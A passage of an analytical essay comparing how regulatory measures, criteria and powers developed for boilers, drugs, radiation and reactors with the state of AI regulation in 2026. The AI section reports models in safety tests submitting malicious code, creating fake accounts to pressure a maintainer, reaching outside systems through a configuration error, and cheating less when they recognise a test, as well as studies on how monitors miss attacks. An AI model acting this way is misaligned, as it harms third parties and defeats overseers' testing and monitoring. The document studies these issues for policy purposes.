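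The physician John Snow suspected that dirty water spread cholera, and in 1854 he persuaded the London authorities to remove the handle of a pump in Broad Street. Most experts still believed that the disease spread through the air. Snow's evidence was enough to justify this simple precaution 30 years before Robert Koch announced the discovery of the cholera bacterium in 1884. Snow did not need to set a permitted level of contamination, because people could get their water elsewhere.

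Asbestos is the opposite case. A British factory inspector, Lucy Deane, reported in 1898 that its dust was harmful. In its conclusions to the first volume, the European Environment Agency treats asbestos disease as a risk with known effects and known probabilities from 1965. If that date is right, missing science can explain at most the first 67 years of the delay, and the 33 years after 1965 must have had other causes. The agency's director wrote in the preface that a lack of political will seemed to matter even more in these histories than a lack of trusted information.

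The date of the first warning also depends on which harm is counted, because researchers often discover further harms later. The European Environment Agency calls this "harm expansion". Scientists recognised the lung disease asbestosis between 1906 and 1929, lung cancer from asbestos in 1955, and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, around 1960. The delay for mesothelioma alone would therefore be about 38 years. Likewise, the 1896 date for radiation in the table of nine cases refers to burns, and doctors established the cancer risk much later.

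The European Environment Agency's cases are more biased towards long delays than the nine, because the agency states that all 14 in its first volume were "false negatives", meaning hazards that governments had once regarded as harmless. Most of the authors had also taken part in the events they described. Joe Farman, for example, who wrote about CFCs, had discovered the hole in the ozone layer. Such authors know the evidence well, but they may date the first credible warning earlier than officials at the time would have.

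The agency also looked for false alarms, cases in which governments had regulated a danger that turned out not to justify it. It invited industry representatives to submit examples for the first volume, but found none suitable. For the second, two researchers examined 88 alleged cases and confirmed only four: swine flu in the United States in 1976, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and a disease of maize. They did not count cases in which the evidence was still unsettled, so four is a minimum.

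## What shortened and what lengthened the work

People have proposed many causes for the wide differences among the nine build times, but most could affect only some of the five milestones. For example, a fatal explosion may lead a legislature to pass a law, but it does not give inspectors a way to test boilers.

### Disasters with visible victims

The most popular explanation is that governments regulate only after a catastrophe. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) calls this view commonplace among scholars. In these scholars' account, a dramatic event outrages the public, and politicians respond with a law. Davies and Smakman likewise write in *New rules?* (2024) that British regulatory regimes emerged "in response to growing harm".

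Authorities gained binding power in eight of the nine cases, but only twice did this closely follow a disaster. Congress passed the steamboat law of 1838 after the *Moselle* exploded, and the drug law of 1938 after a poisonous elixir killed patients. Airlines and manufacturers asked for the aviation law of 1926. In 1954, Congress let the Atomic Energy Commission license reactors, before the country had a nuclear power station. No disaster prompted the rules for recombinant DNA or nanomaterials. The atomic bombings of 1945 hastened the laws on radiation and nuclear safeguards. Counting the bombings as disasters would raise the total to four, but they were deliberate attacks rather than failures of a product or an inspection.

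Disasters also often fail to produce a law. There were about 90 boiler explosions on the western rivers between 1825 and 1838, almost all before Congress acted. The American drug laws of 1938 and 1962 passed soon after a disaster partly because politicians already had a bill ready. *Food and drug legislation in the New Deal* describes a five-year struggle over the 1938 Act, most of it before the Elixir Sulfanilamide poisonings of 1937.

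*Policy Tragedy* includes books and reports, such as Upton Sinclair's *The Jungle*, among the events that scholars count as tragedies. The novel eased the passage of the 1906 food and drug law. If a novel counts as a tragedy, almost any law can be linked to one, which makes the theory that tragedies lead to laws hard to refute.

Junod's finding that disasters expanded the FDA's powers faster than its methods suggests a narrower claim, that disasters speed up the law more than the measurement. Other disasters in the case histories give a mixed answer:

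| Disaster or discovery | Time to a new law or rule | Time to a test or method aimed at the cause |
|---|---|---|
| *Moselle* explosion, 1838 | 3 months | 14 years |
| Poisoned elixir, 1937 | Under a year | None needed |
| Comet crashes, 1954 | 2 years (US design rule) | Under a year |
| Iraq's secret nuclear programme, 1991 | 6 years | 4 years |

The *Moselle* explosion fits the claim that disasters speed up law more than measurement. However, legislators had already paid for boiler research after the *Helen McGregor* explosion of 1830, eight years before they passed a law. The Elixir Sulfanilamide poisonings don't test the claim, because pharmacologists could already have fed the solvent to animals, but the company hadn't had this done. Measurement came first after the Comet crashes, since engineers had a fuselage they could put in a tank and break. It also came first after the discovery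 of Iraq's secret nuclear programme, because inspectors could take dust samples at places they already visited, while new rights of access needed the consent of many governments. Disasters seem to speed up law most when one legislature can act alone, and measurement most when investigators can reproduce the failure.

### Thalidomide in three countries

Thalidomide allows a better comparison, because the same drug harmed children in countries with different institutions. *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany* (Nemec and Olszynko-Gryn, 2021) reports that it damaged at least 10,000 children worldwide, about 5,000 of them in West Germany. The United States had 17 affected births, according to the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*. The drug was never on sale there, but about 20,000 patients had taken it in loosely run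 trials (Embryo Project Encyclopedia, *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*).

| | United States | Britain | West Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of new drugs in November 1961 | FDA could block an unsafe drug | Very little | Registration without a safety review |
| First response | New law, October 1962 | Voluntary committee, 1963 | Stricter paperwork, June 1964 |
| Official approval compulsory before sale | October 1962 | 1971 | January 1978 |
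| Years since November 1961, when the maker withdrew the drug in West Germany | 1 | 10 | 16 |

In the United States, Senator Kefauver's original bill was mainly about drug prices and did not have enough support in the Senate. Tobbell's *Allied Against Reform* describes how drug companies had enlisted academic physicians and the American Medical Association against tighter federal control. The thalidomide disaster changed both the bill's focus and its chances of passing. Kefauver added safety provisions that the FDA had drafted, and Congress removed most of the measures on price competition (*Orphans in the Market*). Both houses then passed the bill unanimously.

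Britain's drug regulation began with a committee that had no legal powers and depended on companies to cooperate. *A historical argument for regulatory failure in the case of Primodos* (Olszynko-Gryn, Bjørvik and colleagues, 2018) reports that by the end of 1965 the committee had six doctors, three pharmacists and a few administrators. Parliament passed the Medicines Act in 1968, and it took effect in 1971. The Act covered only new drugs. A review of the thousands already on sale began in 1975, after a European directive, and took until 1990.

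West Germany's first federal drug law took effect in August 1961, about four months before thalidomide's maker withdrew the drug. According to Voit's *Rechtsgutachten Staatshaftungsfragen Duogynon*, a legal opinion for the German health ministry, the law required the Federal Health Office to register any drug whose papers were in order, even if officials thought it dangerous. Only the state governments could ban a drug, and they had to establish that it was harmful, not just suspect it. A 1964 amendment made companies submit detailed test reports, but officials could still refuse a drug only if the company had done too few tests. A 1971 draft law would have let them judge safety for themselves, but it lapsed when parliament was dissolved. The law that took effect in 1978 allowed a ban on well-founded suspicion. It also required companies to prove quality, efficacy and safety (BfArM's *History*).

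West Germany had about 300 times as many damaged children as the United States but took 15 years longer, so the number of victims does not explain these dates. A better explanation is that the FDA had been reviewing drugs since 1938, so Congress only had to strengthen an existing system, while Britain and West Germany had to create one. West German politicians had also just finished a law that deliberately left responsibility with the manufacturer. Nemec and Olszynko-Gryn add that the drug industry symbolized the country's economic recovery, and that after the Nazi period West Germans wanted to limit the state's role in medicine. Three countries are too few to show how much each of these reasons mattered.

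#### What thalidomide did for measurement

None of the three countries quickly developed a good way to detect drugs that harm unborn children. Thalidomide was easy to detect once somebody looked. The Australian doctor William McBride reported malformations in about 20 per cent of babies whose mothers had taken it, compared with 1.5 per cent normally (*An historical overview over Pharmacovigilance*). A few dozen mothers are enough to reveal a difference that large. But if a drug doubled the rate of a defect that normally affects one baby in 1,000, researchers would need about 7,700 mothers who took the drug and as many who did not (2 × 1.96² / (0.001 × 1²), by the formula used earlier for Weinberg's mice).

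West Germany spent 21 million marks on a study that followed 14,800 women and their children between 1964 and 1973. The researchers excluded 59 per cent of the pregnancies from the analysis because the mothers had gynaecological illnesses or kept taking prescription drugs. That left about 6,100, too few to detect a moderate effect, and the exclusions removed many of the women whose drugs most needed study. The researchers found no new harmful drug. British officials nevertheless relied on this result in 1978 when they refused a public inquiry into another suspected drug.

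After thalidomide, many countries made the reporting of side effects systematic. This was an advance in measurement, but it worked poorly for birth defects, the harm that had prompted it. Britain asked doctors to report side effects on yellow cards, and in 1964 they were sending about 1,000 a month. They reported perhaps a tenth of the serious reactions they saw, and an even smaller share of birth defects, which appear months after the mother takes the drug, in a child whom a different doctor may be treating. William Inman, who ran the scheme, wrote decades later that Britain had made "no appreciable progress" in detecting birth defects caused by drugs.

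*Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* argues that the 1962 law entrenched the wrong tests, because thalidomide does not cause birth defects in rats and mice. This is too harsh, since the drug does cause them in rabbits, and regulators can ask for tests in more than one species. Still, a law written in a crisis may fix a method in place before anyone has checked that it detects the harm in question.

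### Research money and borrowed instruments

The evidence is mixed on whether a large public research programme leads to an agreed measure sooner. Vela Uniform, the American seismology programme, is strong support for the idea. But the West German pregnancy study was also expensive, and years of US government spending on nanotechnology safety have not produced an agreed measure of dose.

One likely reason for the difference is that seismologists could compare earthquakes with explosions of known time, place and size, set off by their own government. Doctors can't give pregnant women a suspect drug to calibrate a test, and more funding could not have made cancers appear sooner in atomic bomb survivors.

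Borrowing tools from another field saves time if the new hazard behaves like the old one. An airlock, for example, holds back a bacterium whether or not someone has altered its DNA. Cabinets from germ laboratories and fault trees from missile engineers both shortened the work. But toxicologists who studied nanomaterials inherited the habit of measuring dose by weight, which is part of their difficulty because a gram of fine particles does not act on the body like a gram of coarse ones.

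### Control over entry to the market

The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) attributes the FDA's strength to its power to keep a drug off the market, which gives companies a reason to pay for research. It cites Amy Kapczynski's view that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a motive to find out. If this is right, control over market entry should speed up the development of both the measure and the criterion.

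Companies seldom supply much more evidence than officials know how to ask for and have the right to insist on. The FDA after 1970 is a good example of a regulator that had both the knowledge and the right. Between 1938 and 1962 it could already block unsafe drugs, but companies mostly sent it poor studies. West German officials could not use their country's compulsory register to keep dangerous drugs out. American reactor builders needed a licence from 1954, but 21 years passed before anyone produced a credible estimate of accident risk.

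### Insurers, courts and industries that want rules

Insurers have a financial reason to measure risk, and those who inspected American factory boilers had frequent accidents to learn from. Nuclear insurers had almost none, and Congress limited the industry's liability, which weakened the incentive to learn more about the risk.

Courts can require evidence, but usually only for their own purposes. In the 1920s a court refused to accept lie-detector results because scientists did not generally accept the method. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* reports that judges have mostly kept the device out of criminal trials since then. But the ruling did not bind employers, and by 1983 Americans outside the federal government were taking more than a million lie-detector tests a year for jobs. Courts helped the FDA more in 1970, when judges upheld its definition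 of a good study, but the agency had to write that definition first.

When an industry wants rules, the criterion and the legal power should come sooner. Aviation fits this best, since the Department of Commerce issued its first type certificate within a year of the law that manufacturers and airlines had requested. Radiologists and molecular biologists wrote their own rules. Airlines wanted rules because they needed passengers' trust, and the scientists wanted them to protect their own health. An industry's support helps but isn't essential, since American drug companies mostly opposed the 1962 law and still got strict rules.

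### Latency, secrecy and opposition

Latency, the delay between exposure and harm, postpones both the recognition of harm and the data needed to set a limit. It slowed the work on radiation, and with the yellow cards even a latency of nine months was too long. But regulators can also be slow without latency. Steam boilers killed people instantly, and the work on them still took 45 years.

National sovereignty mainly delays binding power, as it did for nuclear safeguards and the test ban. Secrecy also delays the measure, because outsiders can't check or improve work they haven't seen. The 1946 Atomic Energy Act made whole categories of nuclear research secret from the start, and the Atomic Energy Commission held back its 1965 accident study for years. In Britain, Inman preferred to settle drug problems quietly with the company concerned. Owen Wade, a senior member of his committee, thought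 publicity would have shown doctors why their reports mattered and got the scheme working much sooner. The main exception is the detection of nuclear tests. Cold War rivalry led governments to fund the research, and seismic waves cross borders, so scientists could record a test without the testing country's permission.

Producers and professions can also delay a law, as they did for five years before 1938. The effect of their resistance is hard to separate from other causes of delay, because the resistance can collapse within weeks of a disaster. Not all resistance comes from people with money at stake. West Germany refused to keep registers of birth defects after thalidomide, largely because the Nazis had murdered disabled people. Experts complained that without registers they could miss a drug that raised the risk of malformation 500-fold.

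### Laws without methods, and tests that go out of date

A law without a test or enough staff gives the appearance of control. In five of the seven finished cases, legal power came before the criterion, by 1 year for aircraft, 10 and 14 years for two others, and 32 years for both drugs and reactors. These gaps show that a law does not quickly produce a method, but not that legislators should have waited. Officials can learn what they need by applying the law, as the FDA did when it reviewed old drugs.

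A technology that changes faster than its tests can delay the agreed measure indefinitely. If a study takes two years and the product changes every year, each result describes a version no longer on sale. Nanomaterials have this problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an audit of an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks. A drug keeps the same molecule for as long as it is on sale, so an old trial is still informative. The pressure test for boilers also survived many changes in design, because it measured whether a boiler was strong enough, regardless of how it was built.

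### The Collingridge dilemma

*The social control of technology* (Collingridge, 1980) argues that people cannot predict a technology's social effects early on, when it is still easy to change. By the time the effects are clear, society and the economy depend on the technology, and changing it is difficult. Collingridge called this the dilemma of control. Many writers cite it, but *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) finds that few engage with his work in any depth.

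Little was known at first about the hazards of radiation and nanomaterials, but that is not true of every new technology. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that a new technology often does harm in a familiar way, for example by giving off a known pollutant, and regulators can then predict much of the damage. When aircraft were new, engineers already knew how to test a structure's strength by loading it until it broke.

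Hormone pregnancy tests, drugs that made women bleed if they were not pregnant, show how hard it can be to control a product already in use. In 1967 Isabel Gal, a British paediatrician, suggested that such drugs might cause spina bifida, a defect of the spine. Urine tests were by then a harmless alternative, but Sweden did not ban the drugs until 1972, and the United States did not until 1975. They left the British market in 1978 and the West German one in 1981. The German maker, Schering, kept selling its version partly to protect the reputation of its contraceptive pill, which contained the same hormones. A British expert group concluded in 2017 that the evidence did not support a causal link with birth defects, so the delay may have harmed nobody, but officials in the 1970s could not have known that.

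Adding controls late is often slow and expensive, but seldom impossible. In plutonium plants, inspectors can't easily add measuring points that the designers left out. But the FDA removed more than 1,000 ineffective drugs that had been on sale for years, and the dose limit for radiation workers fell by more than 90% while the nuclear industry grew.

Collingridge thought nuclear power showed the dilemma most clearly. *Social Control of Technological Risks* replies that nuclear power has done far less harm than people feared. It puts the eventual deaths from Chernobyl at about 4,000, compared with 13,200 deaths from American coal-fired power stations in 2010 alone. It attributes this safety record to backup systems, a small number of sites and competent operators. The paper makes a good case on safety, but it does not show that regulators understood the risk. They relied on precautions for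 decades before they could estimate how often a reactor core might melt.

Collingridge's solution was to choose technologies and policies that people can correct later, rather than rely on prediction. The recombinant DNA rules came close to this. The NIH could relax them easily because the work was still confined to laboratories, many of which it funded. As Collingridge said, control was easiest when the NIH knew least, but the NIH could exercise that control without knowing much.

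### What nine cases cannot settle

This section has tested 11 proposed causes against nine cases. If each cause is either present or absent, there are 2¹¹, or 2,048, possible combinations, and the nine cases cover at most nine of them. A cause can also appear to matter by coincidence. If a cause has no effect and is present in two of the nine cases, the chance that those two are the fastest is 1 in 36. With 11 such causes, distributed independently across the cases, the chance that this happens for at least one is 1 − (35/36)¹¹, or 27 per cent.

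Several popular claims therefore remain open:

- **Whether disasters shorten the build time.** The two cases in which a disaster led directly to legal power took 45 and 64 years, while the median of the other five finished cases is 35. This doesn't mean that disasters cause delay, since a technology that goes unregulated for longer has more time to have one.
- **Whether an industry's support speeds up the work.** Aviation had a willing industry and an easy strength test. The industry may have been willing partly because the test was easy.
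- **Whether more money would have given nanomaterials an agreed dose.** No country spent enough to find out.
- **Whether it is better to pass a law before a method exists.** Nobody can observe how soon the FDA would have defined a good study without the 1962 law.

Historians disagree about causes even when they study a single law. Law and Libecap, in *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform*, describe three rival views of why the US government began to regulate business. More cases would help, but comparing how several countries dealt with the same hazard would probably help more, because the science would be roughly the same in each. Hormone pregnancy tests are a promising subject, since at least ten countries stopped using them at different times between 1972 and 1981.

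## AI set against the same milestones

General-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude, are programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and can write, program and carry out long tasks. OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020, which is a reasonable date for first use. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 would shorten the figures below by about two and a half years. No country yet has a working system for the most serious hazards of these models. That is not unusual six years after first use, since only one of the nine older technologies, recombinant DNA, had a working system that early.

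| Milestone | General-purpose AI, December 2026 | Years from first use | Median of the nine cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised harm | 2019, as a warning | −1 | 0 |
| Agreed measure | None yet | Over 6 | 31 |
| Acceptance criterion | Mostly companies' own thresholds | Over 6 | 42 |
| Binding power | 2023 in China, 2026 in the EU | 3 to 6 | 25 |
| Working system | None yet | Over 6 | 51 |

Legal power has come early by historical standards. As with American drugs and reactors, it has come before a method for using it.

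### Warnings first, then accidents

In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of an earlier model, GPT-2, because it feared misuse. Evidence of accidents is more recent. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes how risks that were hypothetical when California passed its AI law in 2025 became documented concerns within a year.

Some of the best-documented accidents happened during safety tests. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well models could carry out cyberattacks. AISI (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt did no damage. AISI explains in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had given the models internet access so they would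 have the same tools as a real attacker. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened its controls, and resumed most testing around the start of October.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases, in which Claude models gained access to outside organisations' systems. According to the test instructions, there was no internet connection, but a configuration error had left one open. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a batch of transcripts, so the company did not find the fourth case, from January, until August. It then searched 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The January case shows that an AI accident, unlike a boiler explosion, can go unnoticed for months even when a complete record of it exists.

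### Tests that wear out

Most evaluations of AI models measure either what a model can do or how it behaves. In its first two years, AISI studied more than 30 leading systems, and this work included assessing their abilities in cyberattacks, chemistry and biology. Researchers often measure ability with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that a computer or a person can mark.

Benchmarks soon stop being informative. The newsletter Understanding AI traces scores on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam on which random guessing gets 25 per cent. GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent in 2020, GPT-4 86.4 per cent in 2023, and GPT-4.1 90.2 per cent in 2025. About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so no model can legitimately score much above 93 per cent.

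Harder questions only briefly kept AI benchmarks from becoming saturated, the point at which scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish between the strongest models. In July 2025, the research group Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of its FrontierMath benchmark, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems, and the best model at the time solved about 5 per cent of them. About fourteen months later, in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version and Epoch declared the tier saturated, the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported.

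This matters less to a regulator who only needs a pass mark. The boiler inspectors of 1852 did not need to know how much pressure a boiler could take beyond one and a half times its working pressure. But once every leading model can do something dangerous, the regulator has to find out whether the safeguards work and how the model behaves, which are harder to test.

AISI's red team, which looks for weaknesses by attacking systems, showed how hard it is to measure the reliability of a monitor, a second AI model that reviews an AI agent's actions and flags any that look harmful. Real examples of harmful actions are scarce, so developers test monitors on invented ones. In AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), the same monitor missed between 0.2 and 23 per cent of successful attacks, depending on how the researchers had generated them. Two laboratories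 could therefore both test the same monitor carefully and get miss rates that differ a hundredfold. Doctors had a similar problem when they measured X-ray doses by how much the skin reddened.

Developers also have an incentive to train for the test. Keeping the questions secret should help, but it may not help on every benchmark. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market with six AI developers, 13 benchmarks and 51 groups of customers. Secrecy usually brought scores closer to customers' satisfaction, but it widened the gap on a few benchmarks. A simulation can't establish what real companies would do, and its designers offer it as a source of hypotheses.

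### Why training compute is a weak unit

Lawmakers have often used training compute, the number of arithmetical operations that go into making a model, to decide which models to regulate. It is attractive because a developer can estimate it before training begins. For a standard language model, a common approximation is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 500 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on 20 trillion tokens (pieces of words in the training text) takes about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. The AI laws of California and New York set their threshold at 10²⁶.

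In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than this, including some that set new records (Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*). Outsiders had generally assumed that the models used more. A few days earlier David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had estimated that leading models used roughly 10²⁷ operations (EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*).

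Kaplan attributes this to better algorithms, which now get more ability out of each operation. If they cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations to reach today would take 10²⁵ in about two years. Regulators who measure models by compute therefore have a problem like that of toxicologists who measure nanomaterials by weight, because the same amount can have very different effects.

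OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed a different measure in November. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls it an excellent research tool but objects to using it as a limit. It takes no account of the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good answers. A Chinese account of his article, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives the figures behind this objection:

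| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index of abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 0.902 | 149 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. The Claude and OpenAI losses also can't be compared, because the companies measure them on different texts. A common unit would need a reference text that both companies accept, much as the roentgen needed a standard volume of air.

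Kaplan also points out that a developer could make its loss look worse, and so stay under a limit, at almost no commercial cost, because customers never see the loss. They would notice a model that performed badly on useful tasks, which is a good argument for measuring abilities after training. However, the index in the table is Anthropic's own, and the company tested its own models in their best internal configuration but OpenAI's only in the public one. Kaplan's proposal combines several measures, including the model's ability to evade monitoring and the share of AI research that AI itself performs, but there is no agreement yet on how to weight them.

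### Models that recognise a test

The patients in the streptomycin trial did not know they were in a trial, but evaluators increasingly cannot keep AI models unaware that they are being tested. In 96 per cent of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated (凤凰网科技, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026).

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a narrower measure, which counts only the audit transcripts where awareness of a test appeared to influence a real choice, not those where the model merely considered the possibility. Anthropic examined the model's internal workings as well as its text. The figure was 43 per cent for Mythos 5.2 and between 32 and 36 per cent for three earlier models. As cheema complains, Anthropic gave little indication of whether this made the behaviour look better or worse, or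 by how much.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment which suggests that the effect can be large. Claude Fable 5.2, the generally available version of the same model, cheated in 34 per cent of runs on a task with a tempting way to do so. Adding one sentence to the instructions, which described the task as part of a benchmark, reduced this to 7 per cent. The same sentence reduced the previous version's cheating only from 57 to 53 per cent. The work took a couple of days and the result comes from a single task, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. If it holds more widely, an evaluator who makes a test obvious could understate cheating almost fivefold.

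Kaplan's data are similarly ambiguous. Anthropic scored four new models for misbehaviour, and the score fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. Kaplan suggests that stronger models learn good behaviour more thoroughly. But Fable 5.2 also scored highest for awareness of being tested, so it may have done better partly because it recognised the audit.

AISI researchers Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. In the older cases, instruments usually improved with time, but an AI test that works on this year's models may be less reliable on next year's.

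### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

Since 2023 several leading developers have tied their release decisions to internal thresholds, usually for dangerous abilities. In September 2026, for example, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

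Delaying a major product is costly, so the delay is better evidence that the criterion works than a published promise. But OpenAI chose the standard, ran the tests and judged the result, and it could change any of them. The radiologists who wrote the first international protection rules in 1928 also regulated themselves, although they were the people most exposed to the hazard.

Anthropic has drafted a federal bill that would let the government block an AI model if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries (TechSpot, *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*, 2026). Evaluators have no accepted way to predict whether a new model will cause that much harm. The steamboat law of 1838 had a similar gap, which Congress filled 14 years later with a pressure test. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill only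 kicks in if 50 deaths* reports that the Commerce Department would in effect become the only agency able to stop a model. Safety advocates objected that the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised to revise it (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

### What governments can require

| Place | Main legal duty on developers | Can an authority keep a model off the market? |
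|---|---|---|
| European Union | Test the most capable models, reduce serious risks and report incidents | Yes |
| California, New York and Illinois | Publish safety plans and report incidents | These laws rely on disclosure, not approval |
| United Kingdom | None specific to advanced models | No |
| China | Pass a security assessment before offering a chatbot to the public | Yes |

The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. The developer of such a model must evaluate it under standardised protocols. The Act let the European Commission enforce this duty from August 2026, with fines and, if necessary, an order to withdraw the model.

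The technical standards have been slower than the law. The Commission asked the European standards bodies to finish a first set by April 2025, covering high-risk uses such as recruitment, but they missed the deadline. Until suitable standards exist, developers of general-purpose models can follow a code of practice published in July 2025. The code describes how to assess risks but largely lets developers choose the tests and decide which results are acceptable.

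The American state laws are meant to produce evidence for later rules. Singer and colleagues describe California's approach as "trust but verify", in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies can check their claims. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) supports mandatory transparency as a starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules could. But a company can comply by publishing a weak plan and following it. A proposal in the Massachusetts Senate would go further and require large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks. The proposal has divided Anthropic from Google and OpenAI, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

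Britain has the reverse arrangement, with trained evaluators who lack legal power. AISI tests models before and after release, with the developers' cooperation. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute does not want to impose requirements but hopes its work will later inform formal standards.

China comes closest to combining a criterion with legal power, but the criterion mainly covers what chatbots write. Rules in force since August 2023 require a security assessment before certain services launch publicly. Under a technical document issued in 2024, developers should put at least 1,000 randomly chosen test questions to a model and get acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent of them, a clear threshold that an official can check. The questions cover topics such as prohibited political content, discrimination and privacy, so a pass shows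 little about whether the model could help someone attack a power grid.

### Auditors who can see inside

Outside auditors could supply some of the independence that company thresholds lack. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them. At the second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more confidential information and examine the whole organisation. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible.

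Under the proposal, auditors would assume that a company may cheat, as nuclear inspectors do with a government. At present, developers usually grant access through private contracts and can influence what outsiders test, when they test it and what they publish. Paying for the audit gives them further influence. American boiler inspectors had the same conflict of interest under the 1838 law because they lived on fees from boat owners. Brundage and his co-authors want researchers to explore other ways of paying auditors, and a separate body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

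### What others have taken from older fields

Microsoft's eight case studies contrast fields such as aviation and medicines, where products must pass strict tests before release, with cybersecurity and bank stress testing, where authorities use tests more to learn about risks than to trigger enforcement. Weidinger and colleagues draw three lessons for an "evaluation science": tests should predict performance in real use, researchers should keep refining them, and institutions must exist to carry them out. Dave and colleagues conclude from clinical trials and aviation that compulsory disclosure, independent audits and incident reports can keep measurements trustworthy where private incentives do not.

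The AI Now Institute's comparison with the FDA emphasises control over market entry. That approach would only partly suit AI, because a developer can use a model without selling it. In November 2026 Anthropic's strongest internal model scored 186.3 on the company's index, compared with 179.4 for its best released model. A regulator who acted only at the point of sale would have had no say over the internal model. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audits to cover internal use, and Anthropic promises in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessors.

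In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders proposed an international authority for the most advanced AI, similar to the IAEA, that could inspect systems and require audits. Nuclear inspectors can weigh plutonium, whereas the nearest equivalent for AI is an account of how a company uses its chips. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log every computing job, and argue that robust audits could limit the error to about 6 per cent even if companies tried to cheat.

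Suppose that this means 6 per cent of all a company's computing, and that the company has a million chips that each perform 10¹⁵ useful operations a second:

- In a year the chips perform about 3 × 10²⁸ operations.
- Six per cent of that is about 1.9 × 10²⁷ operations.
- At 10²⁶ operations each, this is enough to train 19 models.

The accounts could still serve their purpose, which is to verify a large shift of computing away from research. But like the books of a plutonium plant, they could not rule out that someone had made one more of what inspectors were worried about.

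### Reasons to expect faster progress

AI developers can afford far more research than the nanotechnology firms could, and evaluators can run cheap, quick experiments. They can train a model with a known fault and check whether another team finds it, much as seismologists used explosions of known size. They can also copy the model exactly and repeat a test thousands of times. The remaining difficulty is that deliberate faults may not resemble accidental ones, a problem AISI also found with invented attacks.

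Many of the necessary institutions already exist too. Radiation protection began with volunteers who met every few years, but AI has a government testing institute, specialised laws and professional evaluators. AI regulation can also use methods from computer security, auditing and accident investigation.

AI can do some of the work itself, which none of the nine older technologies could. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written computer-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. Experts had earlier spent 20 person-years verifying a single operating system kernel, seL4. A proof covers every input within its stated conditions, including ones too rare for any test to reach. For conventional software, such proofs could remove much of the delay that aircraft regulators face.

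The method needs an exact statement of what the program must never do. Programmers can write one for memory errors, but nobody can yet write one for deceiving the user, and a modern AI model has no readable source code to reason about. The proofs will therefore help most with the software around a model, such as the barriers meant to keep it off the internet.

AI can also review more records than people could. In its search for accidents, Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged. Reading them at five minutes each would have taken about 450 people a full year. But if the reviewer and the system under review come from the same developer, they may share a blind spot, just as duplicate aircraft parts can fail from a shared cause.

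### Reasons to expect slower progress

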